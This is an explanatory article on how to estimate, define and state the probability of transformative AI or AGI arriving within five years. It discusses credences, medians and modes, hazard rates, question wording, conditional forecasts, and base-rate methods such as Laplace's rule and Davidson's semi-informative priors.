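# The Probability of Transformative AI Within Five Years: How to Estimate It, Test It and State It

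## What a five-year probability of transformative AI is

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. A five-year probability of transformative AI is someone's estimate of how likely such AI is to arrive within five years of a given date. A forecast made in December 2026, for example, covers the period to December 2031. Research groups, forecasting panels and individual researchers publish such estimates, or dates from which a reader can work one out, and they disagree widely. Readers need some vocabulary from probability to understand these estimates, and some care over the word "transformative".

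### Where the term comes from

The term "transformative AI" comes from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which in 2016 was about to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, roughly defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He then gave a longer definition to help readers judge whether such AI had arrived. Under this definition, AI is transformative if it could do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing some other technology that goes on to drive such a transition. It also qualifies if it could do the work of most full-time jobs in the world of 2016, or work that earned more than half of all wages, at roughly the cost of employing people. The definition also includes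 AI-centred technologies, such as surveillance and autonomous weapons, if one of them becomes the main driver of a change on that scale.

AI could lack many human abilities and still transform the world through a few fields, for instance by speeding up scientific research. Karnofsky chose the term "transformative AI" to allow for this. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats skilled humans at most cognitive work, is mostly a more demanding standard.

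Many people take "transformative AI" to mean something much smaller than intended. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser complained in 2019 that readers took it to mean the "fourth industrial revolution" often discussed in business and politics. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. They changed far more after the original industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars, or the "second" and "third" industrial revolutions. AI that mattered about as much as computers have so far would not qualify as transformative.

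Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, then built a quantitative forecast around the term in a 2020 draft report. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* summarises the report's question as how likely transformative AI is by a given year. In a 2021 podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra described transformative AI as software with as much impact as one of the two historical revolutions. The same year, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky shifted the emphasis from impact to capability, focusing on AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. The capability and the impact can arrive years apart, and Muehlhauser had already noted that the full impact need not have happened by the forecast's deadline, as long as it was more or less locked in by then.

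### Why five years

Many serious projects take about five years to have an effect. *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) gives the example of a book, which takes time to plan, place with a publisher, write and release, and then a year or more to change anyone's mind. Doctorates, new organisations, new research fields and large career changes take about as long or longer. In March 2026 Ord put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so a book begun then would keep about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. Ord had earlier assumed there was no time left for another book, but came to think that argument weaker than it had seemed. The conclusion depends heavily on the probability. Someone who puts it at 60% should expect the same book to keep only 40% of its value, which makes a project that takes effect in a year or two look much better by comparison.

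Five years is also close to the length of a political term. A British parliament lasts at most five years, and the window from December 2026 to December 2031 covers the rest of the current US presidential term and nearly three years of the next. Ord divided a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for expecting advanced AI early, by US presidential term. As of March 2026, the forecast gave 28% to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after and 24% to everything later. On those figures, a government that prepared only for the most likely term would have had about a one-in-three chance of preparing for the right one.

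Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study, advise planners to argue less about precise probabilities and to prepare for scenarios that are plausible, consequential and neglected, as defence planners do without first agreeing on the odds of a war. They also point out that a decision-maker can learn little from a bare 20% about whether any particular action would change it. Both points seem right, but planners still need a rough number. Anyone who splits a budget between work that will produce results in two years and work that will take ten is acting on some view of how likely each timeline is, even if they never state it.

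### Credence and calibration

A five-year probability of transformative AI is a credence, which is the probability a person assigns to a claim given what they know. It can't be a frequency in any simple sense, because the event will happen at most once and, by Karnofsky's count, there are only two past transitions to compare it with. A person with a credence of 30% considers the arrival of transformative AI by the deadline exactly as likely as drawing a red ball at random from an urn of 100 balls, 30 of which are red. Two people can hold different credences without either having made an arithmetic mistake, since they may know different things or weigh the same things differently.

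People also hold some credences more firmly than others. In 2016 Karnofsky put at least 10% on transformative AI within 20 years. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would produce an estimate of at least 10%, and highly confident that it would produce one of at least 1%. The 1% figure shows how far he thought further evidence could lower the estimate, which is useful to know when deciding whether to spend money based on it.

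A single outcome can't show that a credence was wrong, unless the credence was 0% or 100%. If transformative AI arrives in 2030, the person who said 20% looks worse than the person who said 60%, but events with a 20% chance do happen. The usual check is calibration: about 70% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance come true. Checking this takes many forecasts with known outcomes, and Sarma and colleagues found that there are too few of these for AGI. A good record on elections or on next year's benchmark scores is some evidence of good judgement, but it is weaker evidence when the event has almost no precedent.

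### A date is a whole distribution

A forecaster who says "2036" is usually summarizing a probability distribution, which spreads 100% of belief over all possible arrival dates, including "never". The table shows a simple, made-up distribution for a forecaster in December 2026.

| Transformative AI arrives | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 to December 2027 | 4% | 4% |
| December 2027 to December 2028 | 6% | 10% |
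| December 2028 to December 2029 | 8% | 18% |
| December 2029 to December 2030 | 7% | 25% |
| December 2030 to December 2031 | 5% | 30% |
| December 2031 to December 2036 | 20% (4% a year) | 50% |
| December 2036 to December 2056 | 30% (1.5% a year) | 80% |
| Later, or never | 20% | 100% |

The median is the date at which the running total reaches 50%, here December 2036. The mode is the single most likely year, here the one ending in December 2029. The forecaster gives only an 8% chance that transformative AI arrives during that year, and an 82% chance that it still hasn't arrived by the year's end. The five-year probability is the running total at December 2031, which is 30%.

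So this forecaster's median is ten years away, yet the forecaster gives nearly one chance in three to the next five years. People often hear a median of 2036 and wrongly conclude that the forecaster has ruled out 2030. Ord's forecast in March 2026 had the same shape, with a median of 2038 and that 1 in 5 chance within five years. Ord's 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest 10% and the latest 10% of the probability, ran from 3 to 100 years. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded that July, Ord still thought transformative AI was likely a decade away.

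In forecasts like these, the mode is earlier than the median because the distribution is skewed. Transformative AI can't arrive earlier than today, but it could arrive very late, and the long tail of late dates makes the median later. An average date isn't useful because an average can't include "never".

A five-year probability does not determine the median arrival date. Someone who thinks current methods will either succeed soon or fail for good might say 30% by 2031 and only 40% by 2100, and so would have no median date this century. The simplest remedy is to publish probabilities for several dates. In 2021 Karnofsky gave more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100, which is enough to sketch the curve.

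Mixing up the mode and the median has caused confusion. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a detailed scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. When the group published new forecasts, several newspapers reported a large delay. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* attributes part of that reported delay to mismatched comparisons. The Washington Post, for example, compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median. By January 2026 that median was the end of 2030, nearly four years later than the old mode of 2027. Kokotajlo's median when the scenario was published had been 2028, so his median had moved by closer to two and a half years.

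### Hazard rates

The same forecast can be expressed as a hazard rate, which is the probability that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. In the table's first year, the hazard rate is 4%. The forecaster assigns 10% to the first two years combined, which leaves 90%, so the 8% for the third year gives a hazard rate of 8/90, or about 8.9%. The forecaster assigns 4% to each year from 2031 to 2036, but the hazard rate rises from 5.7% in the first of them to 7.4% in the last, because less probability remains each year.

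To get from hazard rates to a five-year probability, multiply together the chances of getting through each year without the event, and subtract the result from 1:

P(within five years) = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)(1 − h₄)(1 − h₅)

With the table's numbers, the product is 0.70, and subtracting it from 1 gives the original 30%. A constant hazard rate of 6.9% a year would give the same answer. Adding 6.9% five times gives 34.5%, which is too high because the rate for each later year applies only if the event has not already happened.

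Hazard rates also show why a five-year probability needs a date attached. Suppose transformative AI has not arrived by December 2028, and the forecaster has learned nothing else. Of the 90% probability that remains, 20 percentage points fall before December 2031, so the probability for the original deadline drops to 22%. But 28 points fall in the five years to December 2033, so the new five-year probability is 31%. An undated forecast of "about 30% within five years" can therefore stay true for a long time while its deadline keeps moving.

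### The evidence, and the spread of answers

Forecasters draw on five kinds of evidence. Base rates come from how often comparable events have happened, or from how long people have tried to build transformative AI without success. Trend extrapolation projects measurable quantities, such as computing power or the length of tasks AI can complete, into the future. Models of research automation estimate how much AI speeds up the development of better AI. Expert judgement comes from surveys and standing panels of researchers and experienced forecasters. Prices in prediction markets and financial markets show what people will bet money on.

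No formula turns all this into one number. Even forecasters who build elaborate models adjust the output by hand, and AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) states that its authors' final views rest partly on intuition.

Current estimates vary widely. The median expert in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May 2026, expected AGI in 2050, assuming it comes this century. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This means AI good enough that a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI.

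Part of the gap comes from differing definitions. The panel's AGI has to outdo strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, while the 2027 milestone concerns one occupation. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several other events that people may mean when they talk about timelines, including the first effects in the physical world and the moment after which human decisions no longer matter. The months between the two forecasts also explain some of the gap, since Lifland and colleagues changed their minds largely because of a report that came out after the panel had answered. But Sarma and colleagues found that even when people use the same definition, have similar training, work in the same organisations and see the same data, they often reach very different conclusions.

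## Choosing the event and the deadline

Two people can compare their probabilities only if they have the same event in mind, and with advanced AI they often don't. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% answered that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. Each researcher had to decide which tasks count, how many a system must do, and how reliably. Those who answered that AGI already exists would have to put its five-year probability at 100%.

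When OpenAI released its Astra model in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that it might open the era of AGI, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article. Without a definition of AGI, nothing that happens later could show the hint to be right or wrong. In Cold Takes' *Most Important Century*, Karnofsky describes transformative AI as bringing "a new, qualitatively unfamiliar future". This explains why people care about the event, but two judges could look at the same world in 2031 and disagree about whether it was unfamiliar enough to qualify.

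### Writing a question that two people would settle the same way

A usable question specifies what has to happen, how much of it, whose AI system counts, who will judge and on what evidence, and the exact date of the deadline. "By 2031" is ambiguous because some readers will take it to mean before 2031 begins and others before it ends, a difference of a fifth of a five-year window. The date for judging usually has to be later than the deadline, since statistics on economic growth in 2031, for example, will come out in 2032.

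Here is a draft, made up for illustration:

> On or before 31 December 2031, will a company offer for sale an AI system that can do at least 90% of the tasks in at least 90% of mainly non-physical occupations, at least as well as the median employee did in 2025 and at no greater cost? Three judges, whom both forecasters choose beforehand, will decide by majority vote no later than 30 June 2032, using published trials on real work. The question stands even if governments or companies slow AI development.

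A good way to test such a draft is to describe several possible versions of 2031 to two people and have each judge separately whether the event has happened. In one version, a company has the system but sells it only to one government. In another, the system does excellent work but makes one ruinous mistake a month. The draft doesn't settle either case, so it needs at least two more clauses.

Whoever writes the question must also choose who will judge the outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute chose its own panel, so its AGI question resolves "yes" if more than half of the panellists agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. This avoids having to write a test for each occupation, but it also means that panellists are forecasting one another's opinions. The institute once misreported the answers to a related question, about how fast AI would progress by 2030. It had asked panellists what share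 of the panel would choose each of several scenarios as the best match for reality. The average expert's answer for the "rapid" scenario was 23%, which the institute first reported as the probability of that scenario. It corrected the wording after criticism, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the panel's launch announcement. An expected share of the panel can be very different from a probability. Someone who is certain that exactly 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" gives no chance to a majority choosing it.

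### The main candidates

Most published forecasts use one of a handful of events. Two come from the surveys that the research group AI Impacts has run since 2016, most recently in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. They are "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which is about tasks, and "full automation of labor" (FAOL), which is about occupations. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the full wording of both.

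The Technological Richter Scale comes from the forecaster Nate Silver's book *On the Edge*. Silver modeled it on the earthquake scale, so each level is ten times as powerful as the one below and about ten times as rare. Zvi's *AI and the Technological Richter Scale* reproduces Silver's description of every level, from an idea in the shower at level 1 to a new epoch at level 10.

The table runs roughly from easiest to hardest.

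| Event | Wording | Capability or effect | Which system, and at what cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richter level 7 | "One of the leading inventions of the decade", with a measurable effect on daily life, such as credit cards | Effect | Any system |
| Richter level 8 | "A candidate for technology of the century", such as electricity, cars or the internet | Effect | Any system |
| Superhuman AI Researcher, SAR (Lifland and colleagues) | A company would sooner dismiss its human researchers and "rely solely on automated AI researchers" than employ the world's best human team without AI | Capability | An internal system is enough; no cost limit |
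| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in "every primarily non-physical occupation", on at least 90% of economically useful non-physical tasks | Capability | Commercially available; running cost at most five times that of human labour |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI, TED-AI (Lifland and colleagues) | AIs "better than top human experts at virtually all tasks" | Capability | An internal system is enough; no cost limit |
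| HLMI (Grace and colleagues) | "Unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | Capability | Feasibility is enough; cheaper than people |
| FAOL (Grace and colleagues) | "All occupations are fully automatable": for any of them, machines could be built that do it better and more cheaply than people | Capability | Feasibility is enough; cheaper than people |
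| Richter level 9 | Among "the most important inventions of all time", such as fire, the wheel or agriculture | Effect | Any system |
| Transformative AI, economic version (Sarma and colleagues) | A change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, often measured as "a tenfold acceleration in economic growth" | Effect | Any system |
| Richter level 10 | "A technology that defines a new epoch" and alters the fate of the planet | Effect | Any system |

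Parts of this order could easily turn out wrong. As Karnofsky pointed out, AI could transform the economy through a few fields long before machines can do every task. The economic definition of transformative AI also covers two very different thresholds. One is a tenfold acceleration in world growth, from about 3% a year to about 30%, which no large economy has ever sustained. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters also use the term for automating "a substantial fraction of cognitive labor", which AI might do without growth coming anywhere near 30%.

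In AI Impacts' latest survey, from December 2024, researchers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042 and of FAOL by 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). As the two are worded, they should arrive at almost the same time, since a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues, who found a similar gap in 2023, don't know the cause but suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption". Before answering the FAOL question, people had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers one by one, and then name a job likely to be among the last to be automated. They may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".

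Or they may have thought about when employers would replace people, although both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". This misreading is easy to make. Sarma and colleagues themselves write that the FAOL estimate requires economic deployment as well as capability, although the instruction rules out considering deployment.

Labels are even less reliable than wordings. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which describes a 2019 survey, defined "human-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as machines that can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The same survey gave a second group of respondents the older, much stricter definition, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people, so "HLMI" had two meanings within one study. The Forecasting Research Institute gives its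 full definition of AGI in the body of its article, but a footnote to "AGI timelines" describes a system that outperforms "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". That is a higher standard than the 90th percentile. Anyone quoting a forecast should copy the question respondents answered, not a summary of it.

The Richter scale has the opposite problem, since everyone can quote the levels but few agree on what belongs in them. Silver puts blockchain at level 7, but Zvi disagrees and thinks credit cards could be an 8. Silver also puts nuclear weapons at level 9 because of what they could do, while he ranks most of the other examples by what they did. If potential effects count, an AI system that could end civilisation but hasn't would already be a 9. The scale works well for finding out how big a change someone has in mind, but it would be a poor basis for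 a bet.

For AI, Zvi also doubts that levels 9 and 10 are separate outcomes, because a system powerful enough for level 9 would probably soon lead to level 10. If he is right, a forecaster who gives level 9 a high probability and level 10 a very low one needs to explain what would stop progress between them.

### Four choices that change the answer

A forecast can be about capability or effect. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a system with some ability first exists, when people build it into widely used products, and when it measurably changes productivity, jobs or security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on employment until 2045 can therefore both be right. Which event to use depends on what the forecast is for. Someone planning safeguards against dangerous AI should forecast capability, because a system can do harm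 before many people use it. Someone planning retraining programmes can usually forecast effects instead.

A definition of "capability" may require only that a system could be built, even if none has been. For their questions about individual tasks, Grace and colleagues called a task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it in under a year if it chose to.

Whether to count internal systems matters most for SAR, because an AI company could have a superhuman researcher for months before outsiders learn of it. The company might keep the system private for legal or strategic reasons. A question that includes internal systems gives earlier warning, but outsiders can't settle it without the company's help. Counting only commercial products makes the question easier to settle, but the answer may come too late for someone worried about what happens inside AI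 companies.

Cost and reliability can decide whether a system qualifies even when nobody disputes what it can do. Suppose an AI does the work of an employee who costs $50 an hour, and running it costs $200 an hour. This is within the panel's limit of five times the human cost, but it fails the HLMI standard, and few employers would buy it. None of the capability wordings in the table gives a success rate. This matters for long jobs because a system that gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time, with independent errors, completes all ten only about 60% of the time. "90% of tasks" refers to how many kinds of task the system can do, not how often it does them correctly. The other 10% may also be the tasks for which the employer most needs a person.

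The last choice is whether to assume that no one will deliberately slow AI development. This choice affects how a reader should use the probability.

### A worked example: the same forecaster, two events

In June 2026 Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, published forecasts in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034. He defined the diffusion gap as the time between AGI's arrival and AI actually doing half of knowledge-work jobs, and gave it a 25% chance of being under 3 years and a 50% chance of being under 10.

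Alexander expects adoption to be slow mainly because of regulation, though regulation has delayed even the driverless-car company Waymo by only about five years. Adoption could be fast mainly because AGI, unlike personal computers, could do much of the work of adoption itself, such as connecting itself to a company's software and training the staff.

The following illustrative calculation is not Alexander's. It assumes that "by 2027" means by the end of 2027, and it spreads the probability evenly between the dates given. The chance of AGI then rises by 25 percentage points from the end of 2027 to the end of 2034, or 3.57 points a year. After four years, at the end of 2031, it reaches 39.3%.

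For AI to do half of knowledge work by then, AGI has to arrive and the diffusion gap has to end in the time left. The chance that the gap is short enough rises linearly from 0% with no years left after AGI arrives to 25% with 3 years left, then linearly to 50% with 10 years left.

| AGI arrives | Probability | Average time left before the end of 2031 | Chance that the gap fits | Probability of both |
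|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 to December 2027 | 25% | 4.75 years | 31.3% | 7.8% |
| 2028 | 3.57% | 3.5 years | 26.8% | 1.0% |
| 2029 | 3.57% | 2.5 years | 20.8% | 0.7% |
| 2030 | 3.57% | 1.5 years | 12.5% | 0.4% |
| 2031 | 3.57% | 0.5 years | 4.2% | 0.1% |
| Total | 39.3% | | | 10.1% |

So the same person would assign a probability of about 40% to the capability and about 10% to the effect. A headline could report either number as the chance of "AGI by 2031".

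The 40% is fairly robust. If "by 2027" meant by the start of that year, it would be about 43%, and the 10% would be about 12%. The 10% is much less reliable, because the table treats the date of AGI and the length of the gap as independent, and they may not be. If AGI arrives early because AI has begun to speed up its own development, it may become superintelligent soon afterwards and spread quickly. The probability of the effect would rise to about 27% if the earliest arrivals always brought the shortest gaps, and would fall to zero if early arrival always brought a long gap because regulators and companies were unprepared. Alexander's most likely scenario has AGI in 2031 and more than half of jobs automated by the late 2030s, which is consistent with a low probability for 2031.

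These figures are also from June. Alexander mostly deferred to the AI Futures Project's forecasts and sided with Eli Lifland where its members disagreed. Lifland has since moved his median for SAR from about 2030 to 2027, as Zvi reported in November, so Alexander's probabilities might well be higher now.

### Conditional and unconditional questions

Alexander's forecasts assume no international pause on AI research and no catastrophe such as a nuclear war. The SAR forecasts from Lifland and colleagues assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown". These forecasts are conditional, which means they give the probability of an event if something else is true. An unconditional forecast covers all possible futures, including those with a slowdown or a catastrophe. Somebody deciding whether a slowdown is necessary needs a conditional forecast, but a pension fund or a doctoral student needs an unconditional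 one because whatever governments and companies decide will affect them.

To convert one into the other, a forecaster needs the chance of a slowdown and the chance of the event if there is one:

P(event) = P(event if no slowdown) × P(no slowdown) + P(event if slowdown) × P(slowdown)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 15% chance of a slowdown early enough to matter before the end of 2031, and that AGI would then have only a 10% chance of arriving by the deadline. If the 39.3% from the example is the probability without such a slowdown, the unconditional probability is 0.393 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15, or about 35%. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives a 40% chance that the United States and China agree on a well-designed pause, but that number can't replace the 15% because its deadline is the point at which humans could no longer stop a hostile AI, which may be decades away.

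Some conditions are less obvious. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AGI by 2050, assuming it comes before 2100, and gave that assumption an 80% chance. The unconditional probability of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly 40% (50% of 80%), so the unconditional median is later than 2050.

Conditional forecasts are also harder to score. If a forecast assumes no substantial slowdown and one happens, the forecast is neither right nor wrong, and any bet on it should be void. The forecaster therefore has to define a substantial slowdown beforehand. Otherwise the term could include a three-month delay at one company or be limited to a treaty between governments, and a forecaster whose deadline has just passed without the event will be tempted to count even a short delay.

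### Meeting the definition while little changes

Making a question easy to judge can also make its answer unimportant. The forecasting platform Metaculus has an AGI question whose criteria are reproduced on Longterm Wiki. One criterion requires an AI to pass a Turing test in which the judges try hard to identify it as a machine. Another requires a robotic system that can assemble a 1:8 scale model of a 1979 Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, from written instructions. A single successful demonstration is enough for each, and two people watching it would probably agree on the result. But a laboratory could meet both criteria with expensive equipment that usually fails and is never used again.

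A broader test has the same problem. Dan Hendrycks, Dawn Song and colleagues argue in *A Definition of AGI* (2025) that the lack of a concrete definition obscures how far current AI is from human abilities. They compare AI with a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition, including reasoning, memory and perception. Sarma and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 27% on this measure and GPT-5 scored 57%. A forecast of when some system will reach 100% would be informative about capability, but not about whether employers could afford the system, trust it with a month's work or get permission to use it.

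The simplest protection is to ask about capability and effect separately, with the same deadline. Alongside the draft question above, a forecaster could ask whether, by 31 December 2031, AI will be doing at least half of the knowledge work done in 2025, and name the employment survey or panel that will settle it. If the first answer is "yes" and the second "no", the forecaster learns something about how AI spreads through the economy, without having to argue about whether AGI arrived.

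## Starting from base rates

A base rate is how often comparable events have happened. A forecaster who starts from one estimates the probability of AGI before looking at what current AI can do, and can then see how far the later evidence has to move that estimate. The simplest approach counts the years since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field of research. Building AGI has been one of the field's central aims ever since, and by the stricter definitions of AGI, the field has not succeeded in 70 years.

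### Seventy failures in a row

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out what to infer from an unbroken run of the same outcome. Treat each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, p, and treat every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start. For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging over all values of p gives

P(n failures in a row) = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)

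To get the chance of k more failures after the first n, divide the chance of n + k failures by the chance of n:

P(k more failures after n) = (n + 1)/(n + k + 1)

With n = 70 and k = 5, the chance of no AGI within five years is 71/76, so the chance of AGI in that time is 5/76, or about 6.6%. For next year alone, the chance of AGI is 1/72. This one-year figure comes from Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the same answer as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the 70 real failures and taking the share of successes.

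In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) showed why this is too generous. The rule implies that in 1956 AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance of arriving within ten. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast, and a forecaster who starts out too optimistic will still be somewhat so after 70 years without AGI.

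Davidson keeps the one "virtual success" but adds many more virtual failures. If the first year's chance was 1/N, the next year's chance after n failures is 1/(N + n). Davidson's central choice for N is 300, so after 70 failures next year's chance is 1/370 and the five-year chance is 1 − 369/374, or about 1.3%. Using half a virtual success makes each real failure count double, because the forecaster is less sure of the starting chance and revises it faster. Even so, the five-year figure falls only to 1.1%.

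Seventy years of failure have therefore lowered the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/370. On this model, those failures are weak evidence for the common view that AGI must be far off because researchers have been trying for decades. The estimate is low mostly because the starting chance in 1956 was already 1/300, which gave AGI only even odds of arriving within 299 years.

### Where the 1 in 300 comes from

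Davidson based the starting chance on four reference classes, which are groups of past cases that resemble AGI in some respect. The last column of the table applies the formula above to December 2026 as an illustration.

| Reference class | Yearly chance at the start | Chance of AGI by December 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goals of established research fields | 1/300 (conservative) to 1/50 (optimistic) | 1.3% to 4.0% |
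| Technologies that research fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Below 2.9% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 2.5% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 2.0% |

Davidson considers the research goals most relevant. His 11 examples took a median of 75 years, but all of them succeeded, so he lowers the probability to account for the failures missing from the list. The conjectures have the best data but resemble AGI the least. Davidson calls all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person's numbers could differ from his by a factor of three or more.

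The starting date matters much less than the starting chance, as long as that chance is low. Some people would start the count in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable. With 26 failures instead of 70, the five-year chance rises from 1.3% to 1.5% using the low starting chance, and from 6.6% to 15.6% using Laplace's. Others might say that people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC. Because technology moved slowly for most of that time, Davidson weights each year by its technological progress rather than counting every year equally, which would make the chance tiny. His weighting gives about 139 trials before 1956 and a five-year chance of about 1%.

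### Counting researchers and computing power

Calendar years are a poor measure of effort in a fast-growing field, so Davidson also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI. He assumed that this total grows by 11% a year, compared with 4.3% in a typical research field, so a year of AI research contains about 2.5 times as many trials as a year of research in a typical field.

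For the present window, the past 70 years count as 173.5 ordinary years of failure and the next five as 12.4 ordinary years of trying. The chance is then 12.4/(299 + 173.5 + 12.4), or about 2.6%, roughly double the calendar figure. The extra past failures hardly lower the yearly chance, because it was already so low, while the extra future trials raise the five-year chance almost in proportion to their number.

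Computing power grows faster still. In this version, a trial is a 1% increase in the computation used to train the largest AI system so far. To convert computation into research, Davidson used OpenAI's finding that better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a given score on an image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. The field's accumulated research roughly doubled in that time, so Davidson treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computation. If, for illustration, the largest training run grew a thousandfold between 2020 and 2026 and grows another hundredfold by 2031, the five-year chance is about 4%.

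In 2021, Davidson's own central estimates of the probability of AGI by 2036 were 4% based on calendar years, 8% based on researchers and 15% based on computation. Part of the increase from 8% to 15% comes from giving half the weight to a recent starting date. His overall estimate was 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%, and it included an initial 10% chance that AGI is impossible.

A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the report, objected that AGI has no clear-cut "first trial", so assigning one a probability makes no sense. Davidson's answer is that the trials are a convenient way to spread belief over how much effort AGI will take, and needn't be real events. He also tested a model in which researchers have to complete several steps in order. After about 50 years, its yearly probability of AGI was within a factor of two of the simple model's.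 This answers the objection that the trials are unrealistic, but the first-trial probability of 1 in 300 is still a judgement.

### Growth and the spread of earlier technologies

Someone forecasting economic transformation might instead count changes in the world's growth rate. There have been two on the relevant scale in roughly 10,000 years, the agricultural and industrial revolutions. At that rate, the chance of another in any five years is 0.1%. Davidson uses the same two events for his limit of 1 in 130, but he ties the chance in each year to the amount of technological progress, which allows up to 2.5%.

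In a third reading of the same history, an Open Philanthropy model cited by Karnofsky extends the long acceleration of growth since ancient times and projects explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Growth has been fairly steady for the past 200 years, though, so a forecaster has to decide whether the acceleration has paused or ended. Either way, the projected dates fall after 2031.

Other forecasters look at how long earlier inventions took to change the economy. An IMF (2025) article cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that Britain's gains from steam came only after 1830, partly because steam-powered industries were at first a small share of the economy. Firms also had to move workers into factories to use steam, and rebuild production lines to use electricity. *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of the electric motor, which was available in the 1880s but brought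 large productivity gains to factories only in the 1920s.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) place AI in this class and expect its effects to unfold over decades. Within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% of US adults used generative AI, compared with 20% within three years for personal computers. But Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* put its share of working hours at only 0.5% to 3.5%. Those figures date from 2024, and use has grown since. The electric motor took 40 years. If AI takes as long, counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the large gains will come in the early 2060s. For them to arrive by December 2031, AI would have to spread more than four times as fast. Based on this class alone, the chance of economic transformation within five years is perhaps 1%.

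The class is much weaker evidence about capability, since the electric motor already worked well in the 1880s. Narayanan and Kapoor do argue that capability depends on deployment. As Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes their argument, AI developers need feedback from real use, so each advance has to wait until people have widely deployed the last one. Second Thoughts also gives the reply that an AI extremely good at one kind of work, such as programming, may have picked up general skills that let it improve elsewhere with little feedback.

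oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, attacks the choice of class itself: AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but it doesn't follow that AI will go on behaving like earlier technologies. That seems right as logic, though it leaves open how long "at first" lasts. Narayanan and Kapoor are themselves cautious about short periods. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, describes the social effects of AI over the next three to five years as hard to predict, even for systems that already exist.

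### The record of early predictions

Sceptics also point out that people have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s and have been wrong every time. Some of those forecasts were bad. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would take over the hardest problems of science in about 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his estimate to about 1994.

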